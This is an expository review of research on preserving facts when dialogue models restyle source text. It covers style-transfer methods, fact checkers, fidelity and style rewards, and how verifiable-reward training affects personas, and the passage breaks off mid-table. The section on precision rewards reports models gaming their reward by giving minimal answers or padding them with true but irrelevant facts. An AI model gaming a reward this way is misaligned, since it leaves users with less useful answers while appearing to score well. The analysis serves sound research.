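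Judging by the restyling test, language-model judges may cope better with unusual wording, but they can be too lenient about how strongly an answer states something. *FACTWASH* (Kwon, 2026) studied what happens when an AI system turns conversations into stored notes. In one example, "someone said Alice was promoted this morning" became a flat statement that Alice now had administrator status. Of 20 bad notes from real use, Claude Haiku 4.5 caught 30% and Claude Sonnet 5 caught 50%. On a separate set of deliberately tricky examples, Haiku caught 92%. The samples are small, but Sonnet 5 is a recent model, and missing half of the bad notes is a poor result for detecting lost hedges.

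Asking a model narrower questions may help. Kwon also had a model look at one sentence at a time and decide only whether it contained a hedge. It found 79% of the hedges, compared with 62% for a list of hedging words. Ordinary code can then compare the hedges in the source with those in the rewrite. *Reporting Under Pressure* (2026), a study of how models report statistical results, gives its judge the correct interpretation and asks for separate verdicts on whether the conclusion has changed and whether only the tone has. The same design would suit restyled answers, where the tone is meant to change.

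### Why passing a knowledge test is not enough

Passing a standard knowledge test may not be enough to show that a steered model has kept its facts. Many of these tests pose closed questions with one correct answer, often as multiple choice. Gharsallah and colleagues see a growing mismatch between such tests and the open-ended ways people use models.

On a multiple-choice test, the museum's model might correctly pick 12 euros over 10 every time and still write "just 10 euros" in a chatty reply. A multiple-choice answer leaves no room to invent a café or soften a ban. The question also doesn't show which answer a visitor hopes for, so it won't reveal whether the model is sycophantic. A model trained to sound warm can therefore keep its benchmark scores while its answers to users become less accurate. To detect this, the test has to let the model write in the new style, at the usual length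 and to the kind of person who will use it.

### A combined score, taken apart

Some researchers combine style and accuracy into one score. *StyliTruth* (Shen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) uses a four-part score of this kind to evaluate a form of activation steering that aims to keep a model truthful. In one test, Qwen-1.5-14B-Chat answered questions about common misconceptions in the style of the classic Chinese novel *Dream of the Red Chamber*. The model had no source text to follow, so the test measured accuracy, not faithfulness.

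| Part | What it measures | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Style intensity | Share of answers that a classifier assigns to the target style | 0.9125 |
| Semantic preservation | Average cosine similarity between original and restyled answers | 0.6599 |
| Fluency | How well the unsteered model predicts the words of the answer | 0.2574 |
| Truth and informativeness | Share of answers that GPT-4o accepts as both correct and helpful | 0.5000 |

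The first three parts multiply to give an overall style score:

0.9125 × 0.6599 × 0.2574 = 0.155

The final score is the harmonic mean of this number and the fourth part:

2 × 0.155 × 0.500 / (0.155 + 0.500) = 0.237

The final score of 0.237 doesn't show that half of the answers failed on truth or informativeness. It is also much more sensitive to style than to truth. Fluency would reach 1 only if the unsteered model could predict every word with certainty, which is hardly possible for old-fashioned prose, so the style score stays small and keeps the harmonic mean low. If every answer became truthful and informative, the final score would rise only to 0.268. Doubling the fluency score would raise it to 0.383, even if the answers were no more truthful than before.

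The individual parts may miss factual errors. Semantic preservation is measured by cosine similarity, which a wrong number may barely change. Under the Chinese instructions for the truth score, GPT-4o judges whether an answer is correct to some extent, so an answer that mixes a true statement with a false one could pass.

### Compared with what?

A truth score of 0.50 has to be compared with the same model's score without steering. Shen and colleagues leave this baseline out of their main comparison, but they effectively report it in another experiment, where they set the number of steering directions to zero. Their formula then adds nothing to the model's activations, and the truth score is 0.681. Steering therefore seems to have lowered the truth score by about 0.18, even though the method scored higher on truth than most of its rivals. This loss doesn't show in the combined score at all,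 because the unsteered model hardly ever writes in the style of the novel and so gets a combined score of just 0.008.

A fair baseline uses the same questions and the same checker, with several answers to each question to average out chance differences. A plain paraphrase is also a useful comparison. If it loses as many facts as the Shakespearean version, the cause is the rewriting rather than the style.

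Even then, a checker biased against unusual wording can produce a false result. Suppose the plain and Shakespearean answers are equally faithful, but the checker wrongly rejects 5% of the plain claims and 20% of the Shakespearean ones. The experiment would show a false 15-point loss of faithfulness. Godbole and Jia advise researchers to compare a checker with human labels in their own domain before relying on it. For restyled answers, that means labelling a sample in each style by hand, because a checker that works well on plain answers may not work well on Shakespearean ones.

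## How can a dialogue model be trained to restyle what its source says?

The easiest way to teach a network to restyle text would be to train it on many pairs of sentences with the same content in two styles. Such pairs are rare, so researchers in text style transfer found ways to train without them. The methods for dialogue developed from this work and have some of the same problems.

### Restyling a single sentence

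One early approach encodes a sentence as a list of numbers meant to represent its content but not its style, then decodes those numbers in the new style. Researchers call the space of possible encodings a *latent space*. *Style Transfer from Non-Parallel Text by Cross-Alignment* (2017) uses one latent space for sentences in both styles and trains the system to make its restyled sentences, as a group, hard to distinguish from real sentences in the target style. But the group can resemble real sentences even if many of the restyled ones have lost their original content. Given a complaint about "really slow and lazy service", the system wrote about "a good, friendly food".

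Other latent-space systems train the encoder so that a classifier can't identify the style from the encoder's output. Li, Jia and colleagues (2018), in *Delete, Retrieve, Generate*, found that the classifier can often fail even when the output still contains the style. One such system mostly returned its input with the sentiment unchanged. John (2018), in *Disentangled Representation Learning for Non-Parallel Text Style Transfer*, reported separating style from content more cleanly and preserving content better than earlier systems.

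Li and colleagues preferred to work on the words themselves. Their method deletes the words that express the old sentiment and fills the gaps. To find negative words, for example, it gives each short phrase u the score

s(u) = (count of u in negative reviews + λ) / (count of u in positive reviews + λ)

The Yelp experiments set λ to 1 and deleted phrases that scored above 15. A network then writes a new sentence from the remaining words and the desired sentiment. It is trained to rebuild ordinary reviews from their remaining words and original sentiment. Training rewards accurate reconstruction but never tests what happens to the facts when the sentiment is switched.

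The method preserves the words it leaves alone, but the deleted words can carry information too. One version turned the slow and lazy service into "great and quick service", which changes the sentiment as intended but misleads readers about the speed. When the task was to make captions romantic, the method invented details, describing two dogs playing by a tree as "enjoying the happiness of childhood".

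On Yelp, human raters gave Li and colleagues' best system 3.7 out of 5 for preserving content, compared with 2.9 for cross-alignment and 4.5 for human rewrites. Raising the deletion threshold preserved more content but also left more of the original sentiment.

*Back-translation* relies on evidence that translating a text weakens its author's style. Prabhumoye, Tsvetkov and colleagues (2018), in *Style Transfer Through Back-Translation*, translate an English sentence into French, encode the French as numbers, and train a separate network for each style to write English from those numbers. Training minimises

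L = L_reconstruction + λ L_style

The reconstruction loss is low when a network can recover the original sentence, and the style loss is low when a classifier detects the desired style. Prabhumoye and colleagues describe the two losses as competing, and they set λ, the parameter that balances them, to 15. Their back-translation system changed the sentiment of reviews more often than cross-alignment did (87% against 80%). But when eleven judges compared how well the two systems preserved meaning, they preferred cross-alignment in 36% of cases and back-translation in 23%.

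Back-translation did better when the task was making a man's review sound like a woman's, or the reverse, but the instructions for that task allowed judges to ignore changes to food items. Prabhumoye and colleagues reason that replacing "salad" with "chicken" may not matter in a complaint about service, though it would in an order. The 2020 review *Text Style Transfer* adds that it is uncertain whether the encoded translations are free of style.

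### The missing examples

A dialogue model has to write a new reply instead of rewriting an old one. To give these replies a target style, Yang, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *StyleDGPT*, fine-tuned a dialogue model with three losses, none of which involves a source document. One pushes the model's word probabilities towards those of text in the target style, such as Sherlock Holmes stories. Another favours replies that a style classifier recognises as being in that style. Training with only these two soon produced irrelevant replies, so a relevance loss trains the model to predict what people actually said in each conversation.

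Sun and colleagues wanted replies that also follow a document. Training a model directly would have required triples of a conversation, a document and a reply that expresses the document's content in the target style, but no such triples existed. They had one collection of conversations in which people drew on documents, and a separate collection of sentences in the target style with no conversation or document attached.

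The conversations came from two datasets. In Wizard of Wikipedia, one person can read Wikipedia passages while talking to another who can't. In Topical Chat, people discuss material from Wikipedia, the *Washington Post* and Reddit. The style collections were positive Amazon reviews, negative Amazon reviews and polite sentences.

Disentangled template rewriting, or DTR, connects the two collections in three steps:

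1. A generator reads the document and the conversation and drafts a reply.
2. A tagger scores each token for how stylistic it is and replaces the top 25% with blanks, which leaves a template.
3. A rewriter turns the template into a complete reply in the target style.

According to the source in one of Sun and colleagues' examples, people make a grilled cheese sandwich by toasting it or grilling it with butter.

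| Stage | Text |
|---|---|
| Draft | Yeah, I like the grilled cheese sandwich with butter. |
| Template | ___, I ___ the grilled cheese sandwich with butter. |
| Positive | Certainly, I enjoy the delicious butter on grilled cheese sandwich. |
| Polite | I am so sorry, I ate a little grilled cheese sandwich with butter. |

Both versions keep the sandwich and the butter, but the polite one adds a meal that was not in the draft. To train the rewriter, Sun and colleagues blanked out the style words in the style collections and had it restore the original sentences. The rewriter generates a whole new sentence, so it can also change words outside the blanks. Its only input is the template, so if the tagger has removed a fact, the rewriter has no document to recover it from.

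### How the tagger learns what to remove

Sun and colleagues had to find the style words without labels. They reasoned that a network trained on positive reviews should restore "good" more easily than "pizza", because "good" appears in reviews of all sorts of things.

They split each style collection in half and used one half to train a *denoising model*, which restores sentences with 15% of their words missing. In the other half, they removed one word at a time and compared the embedding of the model's prediction with that of the original word. They took a word to be more stylistic when the prediction was closer. They then trained the tagger on pairs of words to give the one with the closer prediction a higher score.

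How easily a network can restore a removed word is an imperfect sign of style, since the network can also guess many words that matter to the meaning. In an example from Topical Chat, two people are discussing an American football player who has never fumbled the ball, named in the source as BenJarvus Green-Ellis. In DTR's draft, the speaker is "not sure whether" it was him, and the tagger removes "not" and "whether". In the positive version, the speaker is "pretty sure" and claims to be a loyal fan. The speaker is also sure in the polite version but doesn't know in the negative one.

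The source supports the confident answer, so the positive rewrite happened to correct an overly hesitant draft. But the rewriter worked without the source, so it could just as easily have removed doubt that was justified.

The tagger also has to leave alone an apparent style word such as "bad" when it comes from the source document. It can't learn this exception from the style collections, because their sentences come without documents.

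The tagger therefore adds scores from two networks. One reads only the draft and learned from the restored words. The other reads the draft, the conversation and the document, and learns from a reward. Any ability to keep "bad" because the document contains it must come from that reward.

### What the reward measures

For a restyled reply Ŷ, the reward is

R = Sim(Ŷ, Y) + Cls(Ŷ)

Here Y is the reply a person gave in the original conversation, Sim is the cosine similarity between embeddings of the two replies, and Cls is a classifier's score for the target style. During this stage, Sun and colleagues keep the rewriter fixed and train only the tagger, so it learns to make templates that lead to high-scoring replies.

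The reward never compares the reply with the document. The similarity term gives an indirect signal, since people often used the documents in their replies, but they also left details out. In the football conversation, the person only asked whether the player was a Patriot, so a restyled reply that correctly named Green-Ellis might score no higher than one that named a different Patriot. Cosine similarity can also miss a wrong number.

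### Results against earlier systems

Sun and colleagues gave each rival system both the document and the conversation, and trained it on the same two collections. The table shows token F1 for the positive style, which here measures the word overlap between a system's reply and the person's reply. On Wizard of Wikipedia, every system received the correct source passage.

| System | Approach | F1, Wizard | F1, Topical Chat | Average length, Wizard |
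|---|---|---|---|---|
| StyleFusion | Shared latent space | 11.8 | 12.6 | 11.2 |
| StylisticDLV | Style and content separated in latent space | 10.6 | 12.2 | 10.6 |
| StylizedDU | Back-translation | 15.7 | 16.2 | 14.5 |
| StyleDGPT | Style and relevance losses | 21.7 | 20.4 | 10.8 |
| DTR | Draft, template and rewrite | 31.3 | 26.4 | 20.3 |

DTR also led on F1 in the negative and polite styles. Its style scores were the highest in five of six comparisons. The exception was the positive style on Wizard, where its classifier score of 0.338 was slightly below StyleDGPT's 0.354.

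Sun and colleagues measured how much restyling lowered each system's F1. On Wizard, DTR lost 2.28 points and StyleDGPT lost 11.16. Adding these losses back gives both systems a starting score of about 33, so StyleDGPT fell behind because of its restyling rather than because it was worse at answering from documents. On Topical Chat, DTR lost 1.77 points and StyleDGPT lost 7.1.

Some drop in F1 was to be expected even if every fact survived, because the human-written reference replies aren't in a positive style. F1 can't be used to tell harmless changes of wording from lost facts.

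Human annotators also preferred DTR. For positive replies on Wizard, they judged DTR better at preserving knowledge in 58.0% of comparisons and StyleDGPT better in 22.8%, and the rest were ties. The gap was smallest for polite replies on Topical Chat, at 46.5% to 28.1%. However, the annotators judged only whether replies were relevant to the document, not whether the facts were right. DTR's positive replies on Wizard were also nearly twice as long as StyleDGPT's, which gave them more room to mention the document's content.

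Positive and polite restyling made the conversation more appealing, which was the original aim. On Wizard, annotators found DTR's positive replies more attractive than its unstyled ones in 60.4% of comparisons and less attractive in 18.1%. Polite replies did about as well, but negative replies were less attractive than unstyled ones in 58.3% of comparisons.

### How much did the reward contribute?

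Sun and colleagues present their reward as a way to keep replies faithful to the document. They tested its effect by retraining the system with parts removed. These are the results for the positive style.

| Version of DTR | F1, Wizard | F1, Topical Chat | Style score, Wizard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 31.3 | 26.4 | 0.338 |
| No similarity reward | 30.4 | 26.8 | 0.340 |
| No style reward | 32.0 | 24.4 | 0.297 |
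| Neither reward | 31.4 | 25.1 | 0.307 |
| Tagger not trained on restored words | 23.4 | 15.5 | 0.186 |
| Simple word-frequency rule as tagger | 28.7 | 22.7 | 0.244 |

Removing the similarity reward lowered F1 by 0.9 points on Wizard and raised it by 0.4 on Topical Chat. With neither reward, F1 on Wizard was 0.1 points higher than in the complete system. The similarity reward helped more on other measures. Without it, BLEU on single words fell from 32.6 to 28.6 on Wizard, so the reward brought the wording closer to people's replies, though this doesn't show that it brought the content closer to the document.

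The tagger's early training mattered much more. Without it, F1 fell by about 8 points on Wizard and 11 on Topical Chat, and the reward didn't make up for the loss. Even the simple rule, which blanks out words that are common across many texts, beat StyleDGPT on both datasets. Most of DTR's advantage therefore seems to come from its architecture, which drafts a reply from the document before restyling it and then blanks out only a quarter of the tokens. Sun and colleagues found that removing more than that deleted content that was hard for the rewriter to restore, while removing less left too much of the original style.

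None of these scores measures whether the tagger learned to keep "bad" unchanged when it comes from the document. Such cases may be too rare to affect an average, and a reply with only that word changed would still share most of its words with the reference.

### Large models write the missing examples

The shortage of triples is much less serious now that large language models can write them. *One Agent to Serve All* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes WeStar, a Tencent system that answers questions about an author's published articles in the style of that author's replies to comments. The large language model DeepSeek-R1 writes questions and answers based on the articles, then restyles the answers, with an instruction to keep them factually correct.

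DeepSeek-R1 also scores each example for agreement with the article, relevance to the question, style and fluency. Fan and colleagues keep the best 10,000 for each group of authors with similar styles. They use these to train an *adapter*, a small set of extra parameters, for a smaller model, Qwen3-32B. When a user asks a question, the articles go into the prompt and the adapter supplies the style. Fan and colleagues rejected a separate restyling step because calling a large model twice would take too long.

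WeStar checks training examples against the source itself instead of a person's reply, and it uses no tagger or blanks, but the check happens before training. Training then uses pairs of answers to the same question, where the preferred answer has the target style and the rejected one differs from it in some respect, such as formality. These pairs mainly teach style, so faithfulness depends largely on the filtered examples and the articles in the prompt.

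| Method | Agreement with source | Style |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 with a prompt | 4.45 | 4.25 |
| Fine-tuned Qwen3-32B with a prompt | 4.30 | 3.73 |
| Adapters trained on random examples | 4.43 | 3.92 |
| Adapters trained on the best examples | 4.49 | 4.22 |
| WeStar | 4.55 | 4.25 |

The scores are apparently out of 5. Choosing the best examples improved style more than agreement with the source, and WeStar scored only 0.10 higher on agreement than the larger, prompted model. DeepSeek-R1 wrote and filtered the training data and also graded these results. If it tends to overlook a certain kind of error, that error could pass all three stages.

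Such a judge has to decide whether an invented detail counts as style. In one sample answer, WeStar speaks as Huang Rong, a heroine of Jin Yong's martial arts novels, and responds to a question about how artistic styles reveal contact between civilisations. The answer mentions having seen battle scenes on Syrian ivory furniture a few days ago. The carvings may well come from the articles, but the recent sighting is made up for the character. A judge could reasonably accept that as style here, but the same habit would be a problem if the museum's model claimed to have visited an exhibition.

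*Semantic Flow Regularization* (2026) follows Fan and colleagues' method to produce answers in nine styles and has a model score them for coherence with the context. Other researchers have focused on the range of styles. *StyleChat* (2024), for example, introduced a dataset of 24,728 dialogues in 38 styles.

### Checking replies against the source itself

When the source is a database record, a program can check its facts directly. Ramirez, Alsalihy and colleagues (2023), in *Controlling Personality Style in Dialogue with Zero-Shot Prompt-Based Learning*, worked with restaurant records that list features such as the type of food and the price range. They converted each record into plain text and prompted Jurassic, a large language model of the time, to rewrite it with a personality such as "agreeable". The model wrote many candidates, and a program ranked them by accuracy, personality and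 fluency. The accuracy score came from the slot error rate:

SER = (S + D + R + H) / N

S counts wrong values (distortions), D missing ones (omissions), R repeated ones and H invented ones (additions), and N is the number of facts in the record. Unlike DTR's similarity reward, this formula would penalise the museum's reply for changing the price and leaving out the ban on dogs. It would penalise the invented café only if the program had been set up to look for cafés.

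Rewriting plain text worked better than generating directly from the record. The best setting produced the right personality every time, but its semantic accuracy (1 − SER) was 88% for video games and only 78% for restaurants. Converting a record into plain text can also introduce errors. In one of Ramirez and colleagues' examples, a pub is listed in the record as not family-friendly, but the plain text drops the "not", so a faithful rewrite would repeat the mistake.

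For ordinary documents, researchers now often use a language model as the checker. Dutta, Dhamecha and Shivaswamy (2026), in *On Improving Faithfulness of Podcasts from Documents*, had models convert more than 1,500 documents into podcast conversations and checked each speaker's turn against the document. Even GPT-4o often added unsupported material. Their remedy, catch-n-repair, works with any model. It finds the unfaithful turns and rewrites only those, which made the podcasts more faithful.

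A model can play a character convincingly without using its source. *STAGE* (2026) tested models that played characters from screenplays. With only a description of the character, the models stayed fluent and in character but scored 1.53 to 1.82 for faithfulness to the story. Giving them all the character's memories up to that point in the story raised the scores to between 3.62 and 4.96. Giving them only the five most relevant memories made their in-character replies more natural, but sometimes left out facts they needed.

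### Combining two sets of predictions

Sun and colleagues had complained that models answering from documents sounded pedantic. Yang, Si and Lin (2025), in *Breaking the Trade-Off Between Faithfulness and Expressiveness for Large Language Models*, address the same complaint without training and without a target style. Their method, CoDe, has a model predict each token twice, once with the source and once without it, and combines the two sets of scores:

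α × (scores with the source) + (1 − α) × (scores without the source)

The weight α rises when the model's predictions with and without the source disagree, or when the model is more confident with the source. If the leaflet gives a price of 12 euros and the model would otherwise have predicted 10, the source should get more weight. Where the predictions agree, the model can use more of its natural phrasing. A further step favours tokens closely related to the source.

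Tests of Llama 2 7B Chat, a small model from 2023, on conversations with supplied knowledge show a trade-off between faithfulness and expressiveness. Choosing the most likely token each time scored 86.9 on one measure of faithfulness, while sampling among the most likely tokens made the replies more varied but lowered the score to 75.3. CoDe scored 90.8 with nearly as much variety as sampling. Some trade-off remained, since sampling still beat CoDe on another measure of expressiveness, by 34.5 to 29.9.

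### Hiding the facts instead of the style

Shrivastava, Nandu and Mundotiya (2026), in *Knowledge-Graph-Gated Defactualization*, reverse DTR's template idea of removing the style words and keeping the facts. Their system hides the facts while the model works on the style. A program replaces details in a customer's complaint, such as the name, product and order number, with labelled placeholders, so the model never sees them and can't change them. The model, steered through its activations, then writes an empathetic or formal reply, and ordinary code puts the original details back.

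But the model can leave out the placeholder, and then the code has nothing to restore. Across 600 test cases and six Llama models with 1 to 13 billion parameters, the replies contained on average only 1.2% to 3.7% of the recorded details. In a separate test of empathetic replies from Llama 2 7B Chat, hiding the facts raised the share from zero to 0.56%. These figures somewhat understate the models' performance, because the recorded details include labels for the customer's mood and urgency, which a good reply need not repeat.

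The system never showed a customer an unfilled placeholder, but this is weak evidence of faithfulness because so few placeholders appeared. Shrivastava and colleagues attribute the low recovery to the steered models omitting placeholders. They also used a setting that discourages repetition, which may have made the models less likely to copy placeholders from the prompt.

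## Can a reward for fidelity hold the facts in place?

A *fidelity reward* is a training signal that scores a model higher for agreeing with its source or with the truth. Sun and colleagues' similarity reward was a weak substitute for one, because it compared replies with what a person had written instead of with the document. Newer systems can check individual claims during training. Developers who also want a particular style have to combine the fidelity score with a style score, and how they combine them affects which replies the model learns to give.

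Many recent experiments use an algorithm called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). The model writes several replies to the same prompt, and a program scores each one. A reply's *advantage* is its score minus the group's average, usually divided by the group's standard deviation. Training makes replies with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative one less likely. Most versions also penalise the model for moving too far from its original behaviour.

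### A sum, a gate or a constraint

Suppose the museum's model writes two replies to a visitor, and a program scores each from 0 to 1 for style and for fidelity.

| Reply | Style | Fidelity | Equal sum | Sum with a gate at 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.95 | 0.70 | 1.65 | 0.70 |
| B | 0.60 | 0.95 | 1.55 | 1.55 |

A *weighted sum* multiplies each score by a weight and adds the results. With equal weights, A scores higher, so training would favour the more cheerful reply even though it is much less faithful. B scores higher only if the weight on fidelity is more than 1.4 times the weight on style.

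A *gate* counts the style score only if fidelity reaches a threshold. *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) expresses the general rule as a reward that keeps its value when a more important reward is at least t, and is otherwise zero. With a gate at 0.90, A loses its style points and B wins easily. If fidelity is the share of claims that the source supports, a longer reply can pass with more errors. A reply with one error in five claims scores 0.80 and fails, but a reply with two errors in twenty scores 0.90 and passes. If no reply in a group reaches the threshold, the model learns nothing about style from that group.

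With a *constraint*, the model is trained for the best style possible while its average fidelity stays at or above a set level. If that level is 0.90, the model could meet it by giving reply A (fidelity 0.70) 20% of the time and reply B (fidelity 0.95) 80%, since 0.2 × 0.70 + 0.8 × 0.95 = 0.90. One visitor in five would still get the unfaithful reply, which a gate would mark down every time.

A program can enforce a constraint by adjusting a weight as training goes on. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *CRPO*, do this when training models for role-play, although the quantity they hold near a target is the model's distance from its original behaviour. Their rule is

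β(new) = β(old) × (1 + K × e)

Here β is the weight of the penalty for distance, e is the proportion by which the distance exceeds its target, and K sets the speed of adjustment. If the distance is 20% too large and K is 0.1, β rises by 2%. A similar rule could raise the weight on fidelity whenever average fidelity fell below 0.90.

### Why changing the weights may not be enough

Liu and colleagues at NVIDIA tested weights and gates on a problem with a similar conflict. They trained models to solve maths problems correctly in responses of no more than 4,000 tokens. The length limit was much easier to learn than correctness. In one run, a small model earned nearly the full reward for length within about 100 training steps, while its correctness fell at first.

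Reducing the weight on length didn't reliably help. For DeepSeek-R1-7B, cutting the weight to three quarters or half changed the share of overlong answers on AIME, a maths competition, by at most 1.3 percentage points. Only a cut to one quarter had a clear effect. Liu and colleagues then gave the length reward only to responses with correct answers. They tried this with GRPO and with their own method, GDPO, which standardises each reward separately within a group of responses before adding the rewards together.

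| Training of DeepSeek-R1-7B | AIME accuracy | Responses over the limit |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.4% | 85.6% |
| GRPO, sum | 50.2% | 2.1% |
| GDPO, sum | 53.1% | 0.2% |
| GRPO, gate | 53.3% | 29.2% |
| GDPO, gate | 57.7% | 12.3% |

The gate raised accuracy with both methods, but it also made more responses run over the limit. With GDPO, the model became more accurate than it had been before training. The gains were smaller on easier tests, and with GRPO the gate slightly lowered accuracy on some of them.

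A cheerful tone may be like the length limit, because a greeting and a few exclamation marks can satisfy a style classifier, while getting every fact right is harder. If so, slightly lowering the weight on style would do little to protect the facts, and a gate would work better. But this is an analogy, since Liu and colleagues didn't test style.

Adding the scores together also discards information. *BalCapRL* (2026), a paper on image captioning, proves that GRPO cannot distinguish between outputs with the same weighted total. A cheerful reply with wrong facts can therefore get the same advantage as a plain reply with correct ones.

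GDPO preserves more of these differences, but it doesn't determine whether style or facts should take priority. In a group containing only replies A and B, A is ahead on style and B is ahead on fidelity by the same standardised amount, so they tie. Liu and colleagues give an example in which three replies score 1, 1 and 0 on one reward and 0, 0 and 1 on another. They expect GDPO to separate these replies, but with equal weights the standardised scores cancel. The developer still has to specify which reward matters more. *SAW* (2026) proposes changing the weights according to the stage of training, which is another way of making that choice.

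### How a model can game a reward for precision

Even when it doesn't compete with style, a fidelity reward can also favor replies that say very little. If the reward is precision, the share of a reply's claims that are supported, then a reply that says only "We opened in 1904" gets the highest score as long as the date is supported. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2026) point out in *Learning to Reason for Factuality* that a model can produce one correct fact far more easily than fifty without a mistake.

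A model can also add facts that are true but irrelevant. In an early experiment, Chen and colleagues' model answered "Who is Leon Wildes?" by saying he was an immigration attorney, then gave many correct facts about immigration law.

To discourage both tricks, the team, which is based mainly at Meta, gives each properly formatted answer the reward

R = F / (T + 1) + λ log(1 + F) + μJ

F is the number of supported claims and T is the total number of claims. J is 1 if a language model rates the answer above one from the original model, and 0 otherwise. The three terms reward precision, detail and relevance, with λ and μ as weights. A web search supplies the evidence, so the reward measures accuracy rather than faithfulness to a source. Checking one answer with an existing tool, VeriScore, took about two minutes. Running many of the checks at once cut this to under five seconds, fast enough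 to use during training.

They trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a small model from 2024, and tested it on six sets of questions that call for long answers. The win rate is how often GPT-4o preferred the trained model's answer to the original model's.

| Rewards | Precision | Supported claims per answer | Unsupported claims per answer | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0% |
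| Precision | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| Precision and relevance | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| All three, low weight on detail | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
| All three, high weight on detail | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

When rewarded for precision alone, the model gave more supported facts than before, but its lower win rate suggests that some of them were irrelevant. The formula may explain why the answers didn't get shorter. It adds 1 to T, so a single correct claim earns only 1/2 while five correct claims earn 5/6, which still gives the model some reward for length.

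Adding the detail reward produced the best precision but the worst win rate. Chen and colleagues looked at the answers and found that the model was padding them with general statements that were true but less relevant. The relevance reward largely fixed this, and their main model doesn't use the detail reward.

The last row of the table shows why precision can be misleading. Precision is only about one point lower than the main model's, but the average answer contains 17.0 unsupported claims instead of 10.8, which is worse for a reader who might act on any one of them.

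Chen and colleagues used different checker models for training and for the final evaluation, so it is less likely that the trained model had only learned to score well with one checker. They didn't have people verify the results.

### Rewarding coverage of a checklist

Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning*, found a clearer case of a model giving less information, and they respond by rewarding coverage. Before training, they ask the original model each question eight times, split its answers into claims and check these against Wikipedia. They remove duplicates and unimportant items from the supported claims and use the rest as a checklist. The checklist contains only facts that have already appeared in the model's answers, so rewarding coverage of it shouldn't encourage guessing.

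During training, a program labels each checklist item as consistent with the answer, contradicted by it or missing from it. The program then rewards recall, the share of all items that are consistent, and a narrower kind of precision, the share of non-missing items that are consistent.

A small truthfulness model also scores every claim in the answer, including claims about things that aren't on the checklist.

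If the checklist is the museum's five source facts, the cheerful reply's recall stays at 3/5, but its precision rises from 3/5 to 3/4 because the invented café no longer counts. Only the truthfulness model could penalise the reply for inventing the café.

The Baidu researchers trained Qwen2.5-14B with different combinations of these rewards. The table gives results on LongWiki, a set of questions based on Wikipedia, with recall measured against a target of 32 supported claims.

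| Rewards | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0.661 | 0.435 | 0.511 |
| Checklist only | 0.678 | 0.424 | 0.508 |
| Truthfulness only | 0.369 | 0.724 | 0.422 |
| Both | 0.681 | 0.552 | 0.568 |

Training with only the truthfulness reward made the model much more precise but cut its recall by almost half. The checklist rewards alone raised recall slightly and lowered precision slightly. Combining the two kinds of reward improved both measures, but precision stayed far below the level reached with the truthfulness reward alone.

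Li and colleagues say they aim to cover as many facts as possible while constraining the model to stay within its knowledge. However, their reward is a weighted sum, with half the factual weight on truthfulness and a quarter on each checklist reward. Good coverage can therefore make up for some false claims, which a strict constraint wouldn't allow.

Neither Chen and colleagues nor Li and colleagues designed their method for style control, and both tested models that answered from their own knowledge. Their experiments show how to reward factual accuracy without making answers useless, but not what happens when the same model is also rewarded for being cheerful. The checklist would be easier to adapt to a museum's dialogue model than to open questions, because the museum's source material already contains the facts a reply should cover.

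### What happens to a persona when only correct answers count

A developer could also leave style out of the reward. In *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* (RLVR), a program checks the final answer to a problem, usually in maths or programming, and gives a reward of 1 if it is correct and 0 if not. *PerMix-RLVR* (Oh, Oh and colleagues, 2026) studied how this training affects models told to adopt a persona.

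One study tested models with 16 personas, such as a physics professor, a lawyer and a kindergartener, and divided each model's accuracy with its worst persona by its accuracy with its best. A ratio of 1 means the persona made no difference to accuracy. On the MATH500 maths problems, Qwen3-32B, which was trained using reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), scored 0.97, while Llama 3.1 8B, which wasn't, scored 0.71. The difference isn't all due to RLVR, since Llama 3.3 70B scored 0.93 without it.

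This stability may weaken the persona. Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-32B both solved problems as a kindergartener, and a DeepSeek model judged whose answers were more like a kindergartener's. It picked Llama's in 50.2% of comparisons and Qwen's in 33.0%, and the rest were ties.

### Why accurate styles become more common

Oh and colleagues explain the effect with a simplified model in which the persona influences the style, and the style influences the chance of a correct answer. Training maximises

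average reward − β × (distance from the original model)

The distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, and β sets the penalty for leaving the original model. The best solution multiplies the original probability of each answer by e^(reward/β), then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. Before rescaling, the probability of a correct answer is multiplied by e^(1/β) and that of a wrong answer by e^0, which is 1.

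Suppose the original model is correct with probability p when it writes in a certain style. On average, training multiplies the probability of that style by

p × e^(1/β) + (1 − p) × 1 = 1 + p(e^(1/β) − 1)

Take two styles that are equally common at first, with p = 0.8 and p = 0.5, and let β = 0.2. Then e^(1/β) is e^5, or about 148.4, and the two factors are:

- 1 + 0.8 × 147.4 = 118.9
- 1 + 0.5 × 147.4 = 74.7

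After rescaling, the more accurate style's share is 118.9 / (118.9 + 74.7), or about 61%. The reward depends only on the answer, but it has made one style more common.

The shift is modest because the other style is often correct too. Even if β were almost zero, the more accurate style's share would rise only to about 62%. If the second style rarely led to a correct answer (p = 0.05), its share would fall much further, from 50% to about 7%. A convincing kindergartener seldom solves difficult maths problems, so this persona is especially vulnerable to such a drop.

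The same reasoning explains the greater stability. In the ideal solution, accuracy rises from 80% to 99.8% in one style and from 50% to 99.3% in the other, so the choice of style hardly affects accuracy. Real training falls well short of these figures. Oh and colleagues also acknowledge that style and reasoning are more entangled in practice than their model assumes.

### Training with many personas

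Standard RLVR uses prompts without personas, so the model trains mainly in its default styles. PerMix-RLVR addresses this by adding a randomly chosen persona to each training prompt. The reward stays the same and doesn't reward staying in character. But the penalty for drifting from the original model is now measured against that model's answers in the same persona, which discourages the model from abandoning it.

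Oh and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on school-level maths problems and tested it on MATH500 with personas it hadn't seen in training. They measured persona consistency with PersonaGym, a role-play test in which language models judge whether the replies fit the character.

| Training | Worst persona's accuracy | Best persona's accuracy | Mean accuracy | Worst ÷ best | Persona consistency |
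|---|---|---|---|---|---|
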